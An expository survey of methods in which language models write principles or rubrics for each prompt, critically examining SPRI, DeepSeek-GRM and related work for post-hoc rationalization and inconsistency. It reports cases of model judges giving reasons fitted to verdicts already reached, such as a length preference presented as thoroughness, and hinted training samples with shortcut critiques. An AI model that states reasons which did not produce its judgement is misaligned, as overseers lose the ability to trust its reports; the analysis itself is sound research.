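# Post-hoc rationalization and inconsistency in principles that models write for each prompt

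## How a model writes principles for a single prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained further to give useful answers to users' questions. This training needs some standard for telling good answers from bad ones, and several methods use a set of principles in ordinary language. In the early methods of this kind, people wrote the principles once and applied the same list to every question. In some later methods, a model writes new principles for each prompt (the question or request that a user types) and then uses them to answer the prompt or to grade answers to it.

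Principles that a model writes for a single prompt can fit that prompt more closely than a general list can. But they may merely justify an answer the model was already likely to give, and they may contradict the principles it writes for similar prompts.

### Labels, reward models, judges and rubrics

Training an assistant usually starts with a person who reads two or more candidate answers to the same prompt and marks the best one, which gives a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

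The labels contain a standard that nobody can read from them, whereas a principle is a sentence that states what a good answer should do or avoid. A constitution is a fixed list of principles, set before training starts, that applies to every prompt. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for grading answers, often specific to one prompt, and each criterion is in effect a principle. A judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, with or without a rubric.

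Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + …

where each c is a criterion, s is the judge's score on that criterion, and w is the criterion's weight. In their notation a constitution is a probability distribution P(R) over possible criteria, settled before any prompt arrives, and a rubric comes from P(R | x), the distribution once the prompt is known. This is a way of sorting methods, and they concede that most of the systems they survey do no such calculation. The practice has spread beyond research prototypes: Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that commercial developers use rubric-like criteria in training, though the developers document it only in part.

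### From a fixed list to principles for each prompt

The best-known constitution for a language model comes from *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote 16 principles for criticising and revising answers and another 16 for comparing them. In the first stage, a model answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, criticised its own answer under one principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared two answers under a principle from the second list, and its choices provided 182,831 preference labels for harmlessness, which the team used to train the reward model. At each step the principle was picked at random, regardless of what the prompt was about. Bai and colleagues called their selection of principles ad hoc, and thought that future lists should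 suit the intended use and place of deployment.

Later researchers objected that such lists were too general. One principle was an instruction to identify ways in which an answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", but Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPRI* that what counts as harmful depends on the situation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) attributes this breadth to the training method, which may not converge unless each principle covers most of what people mean by a good answer. More recently, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) argues that suitable norms often depend on culture and application, while most methods fix them at training time.

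None of this shows that broad principles work badly in training. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, and that drawing on all 16 comparison principles gave a more robust reward model than using one throughout. The complaint about broad principles is strongest for requests where a general rule doesn't settle the hard part, such as what to tell a particular person in distress.

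In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) kept a fixed list of 16 principles but let the model choose which ones applied to each prompt. In one of their demonstrations, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021, picks rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge), and answers accordingly. Although the selection can vary from prompt to prompt, anyone can list in advance every principle the model might invoke because the wording is fixed.

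### SPRI step by step

SPRI, short for Situated-Principles, removes the list. Zhan and colleagues use two models: a base model M, which writes principles and answers, and a critic model C, which reviews them. The critic need not be larger or stronger than the base model. T is the user's text, and S is a few optional seed examples, each a question with a suitable principle. The description of the first stage below omits the standing instructions that accompany every call.

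K₀ = M(T, S): the base model writes a first set of principles.

In the step Fᵢ = C(T, Kᵢ), the critic comments on the current set of principles and scores it from 1 to 5 for how useful it is for guiding an answer.

Kᵢ₊₁ = M(T, Kᵢ, Fᵢ): the base model revises the set in the light of the comments.

The loop stops when a set scores at least 4, or after four rounds. In the pseudo-code, a set that has failed four times is revised once more and used without a new score. The final set is K. The second stage repeats the pattern for the answer.

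R₀ = M(T, K): the base model answers the prompt under the principles.

Gᵢ = C(T, K, Rᵢ): the critic scores the answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principles.

Rᵢ₊₁ = M(T, Rᵢ, Gᵢ): the base model revises the answer, under the same stopping rule.

The principles thus serve as both a guide and a marking scheme. When the base model revises its answer, it no longer receives K directly, so the principles affect the revision only through the critic's comments.

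One example starts from the question "Should we use the term global warming?" The base model wrote principles that put scientific accuracy first by specifying the type of warming (surface, atmospheric or oceanic), and that also called for a neutral tone and a distinction between climate and weather. Its answer then recommended "surface temperature increase" or "atmospheric warming" as more accurate, whereas the response already in the dataset had described "global warming" as a widely accepted scientific term. The task instructions required principles to be different from the answer itself, but the principle about accuracy largely determines the answer here, because "global warming" alone looks inadequate if a good answer must specify the type of warming. The example doesn't show whether the model was already likely to give that answer before it wrote the principle.

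The critic's scoring guide reserves the top two scores for principles that would also serve "similar questions". But the critic receives only one prompt and its principles, and the procedure resets both models between rounds, so the critic never compares these principles with those for any other prompt. Its judgment of generality is therefore a guess from a single case, and two sets of principles that contradict each other could both earn a 5.

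The prompts share the same seed examples, which seem to influence the principles the model writes. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues used six seeds on subjects such as disability, gender roles and greeting a Saudi client. For a prompt about making a bowl of pho spicier, the base model's principles included "cultural sensitivity towards traditional Vietnamese cuisine". Shared seeds may make generated principles somewhat more consistent across prompts, though Zhan and colleagues did not measure this.

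### How well SPRI performed

Zhan and colleagues first tested SPRI on cognitive reappraisal, a technique from clinical psychology in which a person learns to see a distressing situation differently. They took 30 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support, had four models reply to each, and compared SPRI with a plain instruction and with principles written by professional psychologists. SPRI received one of the psychologists' principles as a seed. GPT-4 graded the replies, using a method that had agreed well with psychologists in earlier work.

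On a 1-to-10 scale of alignment with the psychologists' principles, SPRI's averages ranged from 7.90 to 8.17 across the models, compared with 7.10 to 7.90 for the plain instruction and 8.17 to 8.67 for the psychologists' principles. Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as on a par with the experts, which is generous on this scale because SPRI scored lower than the psychologists' principles for every model. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead over the plain instruction was not statistically significant. However, the scale favours the psychologists' principles because it measures conformity to them. On empathy, rated from 1 to 5, SPRI scored higher than the psychologists' principles for three of the four models.

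The second test, on grading, used BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks in which people have written a separate rubric for each item. Four models graded 2,780 human-rated answers to 695 items under different rubrics, and Zhan and colleagues computed the correlation between the models' grades and the human ratings. They withheld the benchmark's reference answers because the grading model often ignored the rubric when it had a reference answer to rely on. SPRI used three human-written rubrics as seeds for each type of task.

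The table gives averages over the four models in each test, worked out from the figures for the single models.

| What guided the model | Emotional support: alignment (1–10) | BiGGen Bench: correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 7.58 | 0.35 |
| One general rubric (from MT-Bench) | – | 0.35 |
| SPRI, no seeds | 7.69 | 0.34 |
| SPRI, irrelevant seeds | 7.70 | 0.34 |
| SPRI, expert seeds | 8.03 | 0.39 |
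| Expert principles or rubrics | 8.43 | 0.46 |
| One irrelevant principle, without SPRI | 4.37 | 0.20 |

With expert seeds, SPRI closed roughly half the gap between the plain instruction and the expert principles in the first test, and somewhat less than half in the second. Without seeds, most of the gain disappeared. On BiGGen Bench, SPRI with no seeds scored below the general MT-Bench rubric for three of four models. Zhan and colleagues interpret the modest drop without seeds (about 4% in alignment and 13% in correlation) as a sign of robustness, but that 13% was SPRI's entire lead over a general rubric. Much of the apparent skill at writing principles for one item seems to come from having seen good human examples for the same type of task.

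The bottom row of the table shows how badly a wrong principle can mislead a model. It doesn't test constitutions, because a principle about sex education in schools is irrelevant to consoling someone. A carefully written list of general principles might do far better.

The third test used SPRI to produce training data. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered prompts from two public collections under principles it had written itself, and Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller models on each set of answers, for twelve runs in all. They tested the fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. SPRI's data gave the best score of any training data in all twelve runs. The most informative comparison is with answers written under the six seed principles alone, which fitted few of the questions. SPRI's data beat those answers by about 1 to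 5 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues also write that SPRI consistently beat the original models, but it did so in only nine of the runs. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 66.1% to 56.4% after fine-tuning on one collection and to 58.0% on the other, and Gemma-2-9B-it fell slightly on one.

All three tests measure the quality of answers or grades, so their results are evidence about whether per-prompt principles are useful, but not about whether the principles produce the answers or agree with one another. A model could write a principle that merely restates what it was about to say and still answer well. It could also write contradictory principles for two prompts and still give answers that a grader rates highly.

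### When the principles are written

SPRI's base model sees only the prompt when it writes principles. Other methods supply more information, which the model could fit its principles to. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, set the strictest limits. In their system, ReVeR, a model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then scores the preferred and rejected answers in separate runs. The preference label is used only afterwards, to discard cases where the scores contradict it, which left 30,310 of 41,388 cases. Liu and Wang call this procedure label-blind and argue that the model's recorded reasoning shows how it reached a judgment instead of justifying a known outcome. The procedure prevents the model from fitting a rubric to the label, but not to an answer it already had in mind. The remaining rubrics were also selected for agreement with the labels, even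 though the model didn't write them for that purpose.

A model can also write principles after reading the candidate answers but without knowing which one people preferred. In the instruction printed in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the model receives the prompt and a set of responses and must write criteria specific to the prompt, with clear pass and fail boundaries. DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from 2025, also writes its principles after seeing the answers. Criteria written this way can pick out real differences between the answers, but Liu and Wang point out that they may overlook whatever all the candidates get right or all get wrong. If every answer to a question about a medicine omits the dose, a rubric based on their differences will probably not include it.

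Finally, a model can write principles after being told which answer was preferred. Liu and Wang describe methods in which a large model contrasts the preferred answer with the rejected one and proposes criteria that separate them. Developers then train a smaller model to predict those criteria from the prompt alone. The smaller model is given no answers when it is used, but it learned from rubrics written with the preferred answer identified, and Liu and Wang warn that it may inherit the rubrics' bias. A deeper problem with working back from a label is that one preference can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out. Someone may have preferred an answer for its brevity, its warmth or its caution, and the label is the same in each case. A model that has to explain the label will nearly always find a reason that fits, so the fit alone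 is weak evidence that the reason is right.

### Two separate risks

Post-hoc rationalization means justifying a conclusion with reasons that were fitted to it afterwards and did not produce it. A rationalized principle may still be sound, because the definition depends on what caused the conclusion. For example, a judge might favour the longer of two answers because it is longer, and then write that a good answer should be thorough. Thoroughness is a reasonable standard, but it did not affect the choice.

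Incompatible principles are principles written for two relevantly similar prompts that would give opposite verdicts if exchanged, with no stated difference between the prompts to explain it. Suppose two users with similar savings and similar plans ask whether to leave a job and start a business. For the first the model writes that a good answer supports the user's decision, for the second that a good answer challenges it. Swap the two principles and the preferred answers change places. If the second user had mentioned large debts, and the principle had cited them, the difference would be legitimate. Per-prompt principles exist in order to vary; the trouble is variation that nothing in the prompts accounts for. The general name for it is drift: departure of generated principles from one another, or from a fixed reference set of principles, that no relevant difference between prompts explains.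 (Shan and Shao use "semantic drift" for a different problem, in which the wording of a criterion stays the same and the way a model applies it changes during training.)

Rationalization and inconsistency can each occur without the other. The judge that favors longer answers could cite thoroughness as its principle on every prompt. Its principles would be consistent, but they would all be rationalizations, because length would be the real reason for its choices. A model that samples its words partly at random may write a supportive principle for one user and a challenging one for the next, then follow each. Both principles would really produce the answers, but chance would determine which standard each user got.

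Rationalization and incompatibility require different tests. To detect rationalization, an experimenter has to intervene on a single prompt, for instance by replacing the principle with its opposite and checking whether the verdict changes. To detect incompatibility, the experimenter has to swap principles between at least two similar prompts and compare the verdicts. Zhan and colleagues ran neither test on SPRI's principles. Their run with an irrelevant principle comes closest to the first test. It shows that a principle from outside can change a model's answer substantially, but not whether a principle the model wrote itself has the same effect.

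## Why a principle written after the prompt may not constrain the answer

A principle in a constitution applies to many prompts, most of which its writers never saw. Someone who adds a principle because it gives the right answer to one question has to accept what it implies for the others. A principle that a model writes for a single prompt has no consequences for other prompts unless somebody applies it to them.

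### The argument in symbols

Let x be the prompt, P the principles and y the answer. With a constitution,

y = f(x, P)

where f stands for whatever the model does to turn a prompt and some principles into an answer, and P is the same for every x. With per-prompt principles the model first produces P = g(x), so that

y = f(x, g(x)).

Only x remains on the right-hand side. Writing the principles is now an intermediate step between prompt and answer, and no term in the formula connects how the model treats one prompt with how it treats another.

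With a constitution, the answer also depends only on the prompt once P is fixed. But anyone can read P in advance, and changing it affects every prompt it applies to. Predicting what g will return requires knowing how the model behaves on each prompt, and that behaviour is what developers wanted the principles to control.

Choosing a principle separately for each prompt allows many more patterns of answers than applying one principle throughout. Suppose there are 20 prompts, and the model can either help or decline in each case. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. A developer who must choose one of 1,000 principles and apply it to every prompt can produce at most 1,000 of these sets. If the model can choose from the same 1,000 principles separately for each prompt, and for every prompt at least one principle supports helping and one supports declining, it can produce all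 1,048,576.

That last condition is empirical, though it seems easy to meet. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) instructed a model to argue that an answer was plausible, "no matter what", and used a matching instruction to make it argue against the answer. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric favors an answer that points out the missing information, while the model-written rubric favors one that assumes 3% and calculates the savings.

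The formula shows only what the procedure permits. In practice, one model writes all the principles, and its habits may lead it to treat similar prompts alike. But then the consistency comes from unwritten habits, which an auditor can't discover by reading the principles for one prompt.

### When the model already favours an answer

If the model leans towards an answer, a, before it writes the principles, then P = g(x, a). In the extreme case, g always returns a principle that favours a, whatever a is, so every answer passes and passing doesn't change the odds that an answer is good. If the principle were independent of the answer, and, for example, 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones satisfied it, passing would triple those odds.

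Methods that derive rubrics from a preference label create a similar dependence. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses an instruction to write criteria that the preferred answer satisfies better, while *CDRRM* (2026) keeps only rubrics that lead a model to the known preference. A developer may want the rubric to match the label, but a match can't show that the label was right.

SPRI avoids this open dependence because its base model is given only the prompt. But the model's leaning also depends on the prompt. If a = a(x), then g(x, a(x)) is also a function of x, and the principles still appear after the prompt and before the answer. A manager who has already decided to hire a friend can still write the job description first. The order alone therefore can't establish that the principles produced the answer. Only experiments can show whether language models settle on answers before writing the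 principles.

Writing the principles first at least keeps a model from fitting them to details it has not seen, such as the exact wording of another model's answers.

### Many principles fit one verdict

An answer can fit several principles, so it may not reveal which one the assistant used, if it used any. Suppose an employer's confidential plan for pay talks has leaked to a newspaper. The employer runs the messaging service that its staff use, and it asks an assistant whether to read their private messages to find the source. The assistant advises against it. That advice fits the principle that a good answer protects private messages, but it also fits principles of protecting people who talk to the press, siding with staff against employers, and avoiding legal risk.

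Further cases narrow the choice of principle. If a trade union makes the same request about its members' messages and the assistant helps, the principles about private messages and the press no longer fit both verdicts. The principle of siding with staff against employers still fits, since the union is not asking as an employer. But if the union then asks to read the messages of its own office staff and the assistant helps again, that principle fails too, because the union is their employer.

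If half of 1,000 possible principles fit any one verdict, and each new case halves the remainder, then 500 principles fit one verdict, 250 fit two, and about one fits ten. These numbers are idealised, but in general a new case can shorten the list and never lengthen it. A principle written for a single prompt has to fit only one verdict, so the model has all 500 to choose from each time.

Different lists of principles can predict the same human preferences about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had two models infer principles from the same collection of human preferences about conversations. One list stressed understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships. The other included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. A judge using the first list predicted 65.7%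 of the preferences in a separate test set, and a judge using the second predicted 66.0%. The team chose this pair because the scores were so close, so the result doesn't show how common such pairs are. Both judges were wrong on about a third of the preferences, compared with half for random guessing.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers principles from preference labels, and the method produced principles for reversed labels as well as for the originals. With 324 comparisons for writing the principles and 324 for testing them, a judge guided by the principles for the reversed labels agreed with 61% of those labels, compared with 34% for a judge without them. The principles had real content, since they carried over to comparisons that the method had not used. The results also show that a model can write workable principles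 for a set of verdicts and for its opposite. Findeis and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the original annotators used any of the principles, and that several lists may explain the data equally well.

Extra cases don't constrain a principle if the model can add an exception for each one. For example, "Protect private messages, except when a union asks" fits the first two verdicts above. Some methods therefore restrict the wording. The instruction in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) requires every criterion to be a "universal principle" and forbids names, places or numbers from the request. This prevents the crudest fitting, but generally worded principles can still conflict. "Respect people's privacy" and "help organizations protect confidential information" contain no names or numbers, and a model could write one for the employer and the other for the union.

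### Exchanging the principles

The exchange test shows the conflict. Suppose the employer and the union send nearly identical requests. Each runs its own messaging service, each has had a confidential plan for pay talks leaked to a newspaper, and neither has warned anyone that it might read private messages. For the employer, the model writes the privacy principle that a good answer discourages anyone from reading private messages without the writers' consent. For the union, it writes the confidentiality principle that a good answer helps an organization protect its plans, if necessary by searching messages on its own system.

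| Who asks | Under the privacy principle | Under the confidentiality principle |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Advise against (original verdict) | Help |
| Union | Advise against | Help (original verdict) |

Swapping the principles reverses both verdicts. Within each column, the employer and the union receive the same treatment, so who is asking makes no difference once a principle is in place. The asker's identity affected only which principle the model wrote, and neither principle contains a reason for that choice.

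Both principles are reasonable, and someone who read only one of the answers would probably find nothing wrong with it. A reader would notice the conflict only by comparing the two.

### Differences that could justify the two verdicts

The employer and the union might still deserve different answers. An employer can dismiss the person it identifies, while a union can usually only expel a member. Private messages among staff might include plans for the pay talks, which would give the employer an advantage unrelated to the leak. If, in the prompts, the union's members had agreed to searches and the company's staff had not, that would matter too, and so might any difference in the law. The organization's popularity and the model's sympathy with its politics seem less relevant to how private a message is.

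A single principle could support both original verdicts without contradiction: an organization that can dismiss someone needs stronger grounds for reading that person's messages. The principle also applies to other requests. If the union asks about reading the messages of its own office staff, whom it can dismiss, the assistant should advise against it. If an employers' association wants to trace a leak among its member firms, the assistant should help, because the association has no such power over them. If the assistant instead helps the union with its staff and refuses the association, the power to dismiss was not the reason it treated the original cases differently.

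Some principle will always reconcile two verdicts, even if it is only "help unions and refuse employers". Logic alone therefore can't settle whether a difference between two cases justifies different verdicts. That takes a moral judgement, or sometimes a legal one. But anyone with access to the model can test whether it treats the same difference the same way in further cases.

Supporters of per-prompt principles can reply that the method is meant to be sensitive to context. Zhan and colleagues do not want SPRI's principles to generalise, and they regard principles tailored to each query as more precise. But a constant principle can also give different answers in different circumstances, as the one about the power to dismiss does. The advantage of reading the prompt first is that the model may notice a relevant fact that a constitution's writers did not foresee. The argument above does not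 count against this advantage, but nothing obliges the model to give the same fact the same weight next time.

A specific principle doesn't have to contradict a general one. "Protect private messages" is compatible with "open them if someone's life is in immediate danger", because the emergency principle applies to fewer cases and includes the reason it takes priority. It gives no verdict on the employer's request, since nobody is in danger. SPRI's principle about respect for Vietnamese cuisine likewise gives no verdict on the term "global warming". The exchange test finds a conflict only where each principle applies to the other prompt and reverses the verdict there. Most differences between per-prompt principles will therefore be harmless.

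### Wechsler's demand for neutral principles

Lawyers have long argued over a similar requirement for judges. In his Harvard lecture *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, Wechsler (1959) argued that judges must rest each decision on grounds of "adequate neutrality and generality", and should test those grounds against the other cases the principle implies, preferably ones with an opposing interest. The employers' association above is such a case.

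Wechsler criticised people who judge a ruling by who won. He argued that someone who condemns a decision knowing only that it favoured a labour union must accept that a person with different sympathies and the same information may just as properly applaud it. He asked how many of those who attacked congressional investigations of suspected Communists on constitutional grounds had felt obliged to attack the investigations of the businessman Goldfine or the union leader Hoffa.

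Wechsler did not think that a consistent person must always help the same side. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented in the *Dred Scott* case, arguing that a free Black man could be a citizen and that Congress could forbid slavery in a territory. In 1862 he argued that President Lincoln's proclamation freeing slaves in the rebel states was unconstitutional. The record of Curtis's Harvard class called the second opinion "seemingly adverse" to the first. Wechsler mocked this as the view of someone who cared only whether Curtis had helped or hindered the freeing of the slaves. A single view about the separate powers of Congress and the president could support both opinions. Because opposite results don't prove that the principles are incompatible, the test exchanges the principles instead of just comparing the answers.

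The demand has serious critics. *Neutral Principles in the 1950's* examines how Wechsler came to believe that defending freedom also required defending the legality of racial domination. Even if its explanation is wrong, the essay points to a limit of the exchange test. A model that gave every organization permission to read private messages would pass, however bad the advice. The test detects unequal treatment, but deciding whether the common treatment is right requires a separate judgement.

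Wechsler also limited his demand to courts. He accepted that legislatures and executives may choose between values without this kind of reasoned justification, and one might say the same of an assistant that only offers advice. A model is more like a court when its principles are used to produce training scores, because its verdicts on many prompts then shape a single assistant. That assistant may learn to distinguish employers from unions even though no principle includes that distinction.

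### Courts and constitutions also leave room for choice

Courts write their reasons after a case arrives, just as SPRI writes its principles after a prompt arrives, but a court's reasons bind later cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how American courts follow earlier rulings, rank some laws above others and use established rules for reading statutes. It finds few counterparts to these safeguards in training methods based on constitutions. SPRI has even less to keep its principles consistent across prompts, since it consults neither its earlier principles nor a shared text. A developer could change this by showing the model its past principles for similar prompts. P would then be g(x, H), where H is the record of earlier cases, and the principle would again depend on something besides the prompt.

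A constitution constrains a model less tightly than the formula y = f(x, P) suggests, because someone has to decide which principles apply and how to weigh them when they conflict. If that decision also varies from prompt to prompt, the formula becomes y = f(x, P, i(x)), where i is the model's interpretation of the constitution, and i restores the freedom that g provided. For example, a constitution that contained both the privacy principle and the confidentiality principle would let a judge reach either verdict on the employer's request.

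Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and compared a language model's judgements with a simple majority vote among the principles, and the two agreed only 73% of the time. Judges also often disagreed over single rules from a published constitution in a study by He and colleagues. The logical contrast between fixed and per-prompt principles is therefore greatest for a single clear principle with a settled reading, and it shrinks as a constitution becomes longer and vaguer. Even with a vague constitution, though, a critic can compare two conflicting readings of the same sentence and ask which is right, whereas two per-prompt principles may have no sentence in common to argue about.

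### When the judge ignores the principle

The exchange test assumes that whoever reaches the new verdict applies the new principle. People can do this for the employer and the union by reading the two sentences, but a language model may not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The researchers used a model to reverse the criteria and left the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have reversed its verdicts, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another.

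Some of these failures may come from the criteria rather than the judge. If a criterion requires a low dose and its reverse requires a high one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand but report only a qualitative check. The judge is also small and old by current standards. The study reversed single human-written criteria, whereas the exchange test would swap model-written principles between two prompts. Its figures therefore don't estimate how often per-prompt principles conflict.

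A test run by a model could mislead. If the principles don't influence the model's verdicts, which is a sign of rationalization, the employer and the union will get the same verdicts after the principles are swapped as before, and the two principles will look compatible. An experimenter therefore needs to check separately what each principle implies for each prompt, preferably by having people decide, and whether the model's verdict follows the principle.

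## What happens when the writer of the principles sees the answers

SPRI's base model can fit its principles only to the prompt. A model that also reads the candidate answers can fit its principles to those answers, and if the developer tells it which answer people preferred, it can fit them to that preference. Developers use both arrangements in training, and several have published tests of their own designs. These tests mostly measure accuracy, meaning how often a judge picks the answer labeled as better, so they provide only indirect evidence about rationalization.

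### How DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles

DeepSeek-GRM is a reward model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed it to judge answers in writing instead of just returning a number. It reads a prompt x and candidate answers y₁ to yₙ, and works in two steps:

P = g(x, y₁, …, yₙ)

C = r(x, y₁, …, yₙ, P)

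P is the set of principles, and C is a critique that ends with a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. One model writes both. Unlike in SPRI, the answers appear inside g.

The standing instructions give four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and ask the model to add weighted criteria specific to the request. For one programming task, the model gave 40% to correct calculation, 30% to readable code, 20% to edge cases and 10% to efficiency. Because the model sets the weights after reading the answers, it can favour one answer even if every principle is reasonable. A neat program with a small error will beat a clumsy correct one if readability has enough weight. Liu and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the principles were sound in most cases but that the weights sometimes caused the error.

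### Principles before any training

Before training the model, the team tested whether principles help a judge. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote principles for each benchmark item and then scored the answers. It did this four times per item, and the team kept the principles that led to scores matching the correct label. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model from Google, then judged the items without principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with GPT-4o's filtered principles. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two sets of answer pairs, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

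| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered by the label | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered by the label | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles, while Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard and lost a little on IFEval. Liu and colleagues conclude that suitable principles improve judgement, but that models don't reliably write them without help.

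The filtered principles had an unfair advantage, however, because the team selected them using the labels of the same items it measured the gain on. Suppose only the better answer to some question contains a worked example. The principle "a good answer includes a worked example" would pass the filter, and the next judge could pick the better answer almost from the principle alone. Gemma's further rise from 64.0 to 68.0 may reflect better standards, hints of this kind, or the help of a stronger model.

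Given that advantage, GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points is surprisingly small. Every principle that passed had already accompanied a correct verdict by GPT-4o on the same item. Either GPT-4o's four attempts nearly always gave the same verdict, or GPT-4o often failed to reach the correct verdict again when given a principle that had accompanied it before. Unless the four sets of principles were almost identical, both explanations suggest that GPT-4o's verdicts depended more on its reading of the answers than on the principles.

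### Two stages of training

The first training stage is rejective fine-tuning, which means training a model on selected examples of its task. An existing DeepSeek model wrote principles, a critique and scores three times for each item. The team discarded every output that did not give the labelled best answer the highest score, and every item that the model got right all three times, since those were too easy to teach anything. The team then mixed the remaining examples, about 186,000, with about a million general instruction-following examples.

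The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. The model again writes principles, a critique and scores. Its reward is +1 if the labelled best answer has the highest score and −1 otherwise. For items with a single answer, the score has to match a label of correct or incorrect. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model keeps the text in the expected format.

In both stages, only the scores determine whether an output counts as good. If the model identifies the better answer first and then writes a plausible principle to match, it earns the same +1 as when the principle determined its choice. The training will favour better principles to the extent that they lead to more correct verdicts, but it will also reinforce any principle that accompanies a correct verdict, whether or not the principle led to it.

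### Hinted sampling

For some items the DeepSeek model hardly ever produced correct scores, so the team also used "hinted sampling", in which the prompt included which answer was best and the model wrote its principles and critique once. The team still discarded any output whose scores disagreed with the label. With hinted sampling, the principles come from g(x, y₁, …, yₙ, ℓ), where ℓ is the label.

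Hinted samples are the clearest case of post-hoc reasons in any of these pipelines. The model had the verdict before it wrote anything, so the principles can't have led to it. Liu and colleagues noticed that the hinted outputs sometimes took a shortcut in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. On a mathematics problem, for example, a model that knows which solution is right can declare the other one wrong without looking for the mistake. They saw this as a reason to add the second stage, where the model gets no hint.

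They also measured how much each kind of sample contributed. After the first stage, the model averaged 68.8 over four benchmarks. It averaged 68.0 without the hinted samples, 67.4 without the unhinted ones, and 66.1 without either. They suggest that the unhinted samples matter more because of the shortcuts. That inference rests on a small difference, and the 68.0 may be an error. The four scores listed for the version without hinted samples average 67.7, although the averages for the other versions match their scores. If 67.7 is correct, leaving out the hinted samples lowers the average by 1.1 points, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowers it by 1.4.

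On either figure, training on hinted samples made the model more accurate on new items, even though a model had written the reasons in those samples for a verdict it already knew. A developer who watches only accuracy would have good reason to keep them. They weren't essential, though. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7 without any of the first stage's selected critiques, and the two stages together reached 69.9.

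### What DeepSeek-GRM's principles add

When Liu and colleagues removed principle writing from the full method, the average score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. They also gave the trained model's principles to GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.1 on Chat Hard and from 56.0 to 58.3 on IFEval. Both scores are slightly higher than GPT-4o's scores with the principles filtered by the label. The text of the principles evidently improves a second model's accuracy.

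But DeepSeek-GRM had read both answers before it wrote the principles. Its own accuracy on Chat Hard was 78.3, almost the same as GPT-4o's when GPT-4o used those principles. The principles may have been good standards that GPT-4o then applied, or they may have revealed which answer DeepSeek-GRM favored, and GPT-4o may have chosen the same one. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by having GPT-4o apply the same principles to new answers to the same prompts. The principles should still improve its accuracy if they are good standards, but not if they only revealed a preference between the original answers.

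A sound principle can also fail to determine the verdict. In one printed example, DeepSeek-GRM judged the same two programs three times, with correctness among its criteria each time. Once it found a mistake in both programs and gave each an 8. Twice it found the mistake in only one and preferred the other, which was also the one labelled better. The verdicts differed because the critiques did, and no one could have predicted any of them from the principles alone.

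### Criteria written to explain a known preference

Some methods tell the model the preferred answer for every item, an idea that goes back at least to Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2024). In that method, a model sees one comparison at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. These are after-the-fact explanations by design, and most of the method consists of testing them. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then records, for every comparison, whether each remaining principle favours the first text, favours the second or does not apply. Findeis and colleagues discard principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons, which removes any that fit only the comparison they came from. They rank the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

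They also tried the method on artificial labels that followed three known rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it recovered often matched the rules closely. Experimenters can check an explanation of artificial labels against the real cause because they chose that cause, but they can't do this with human labels. Later attempts to reconstruct human preferences from principles face the same difficulty.

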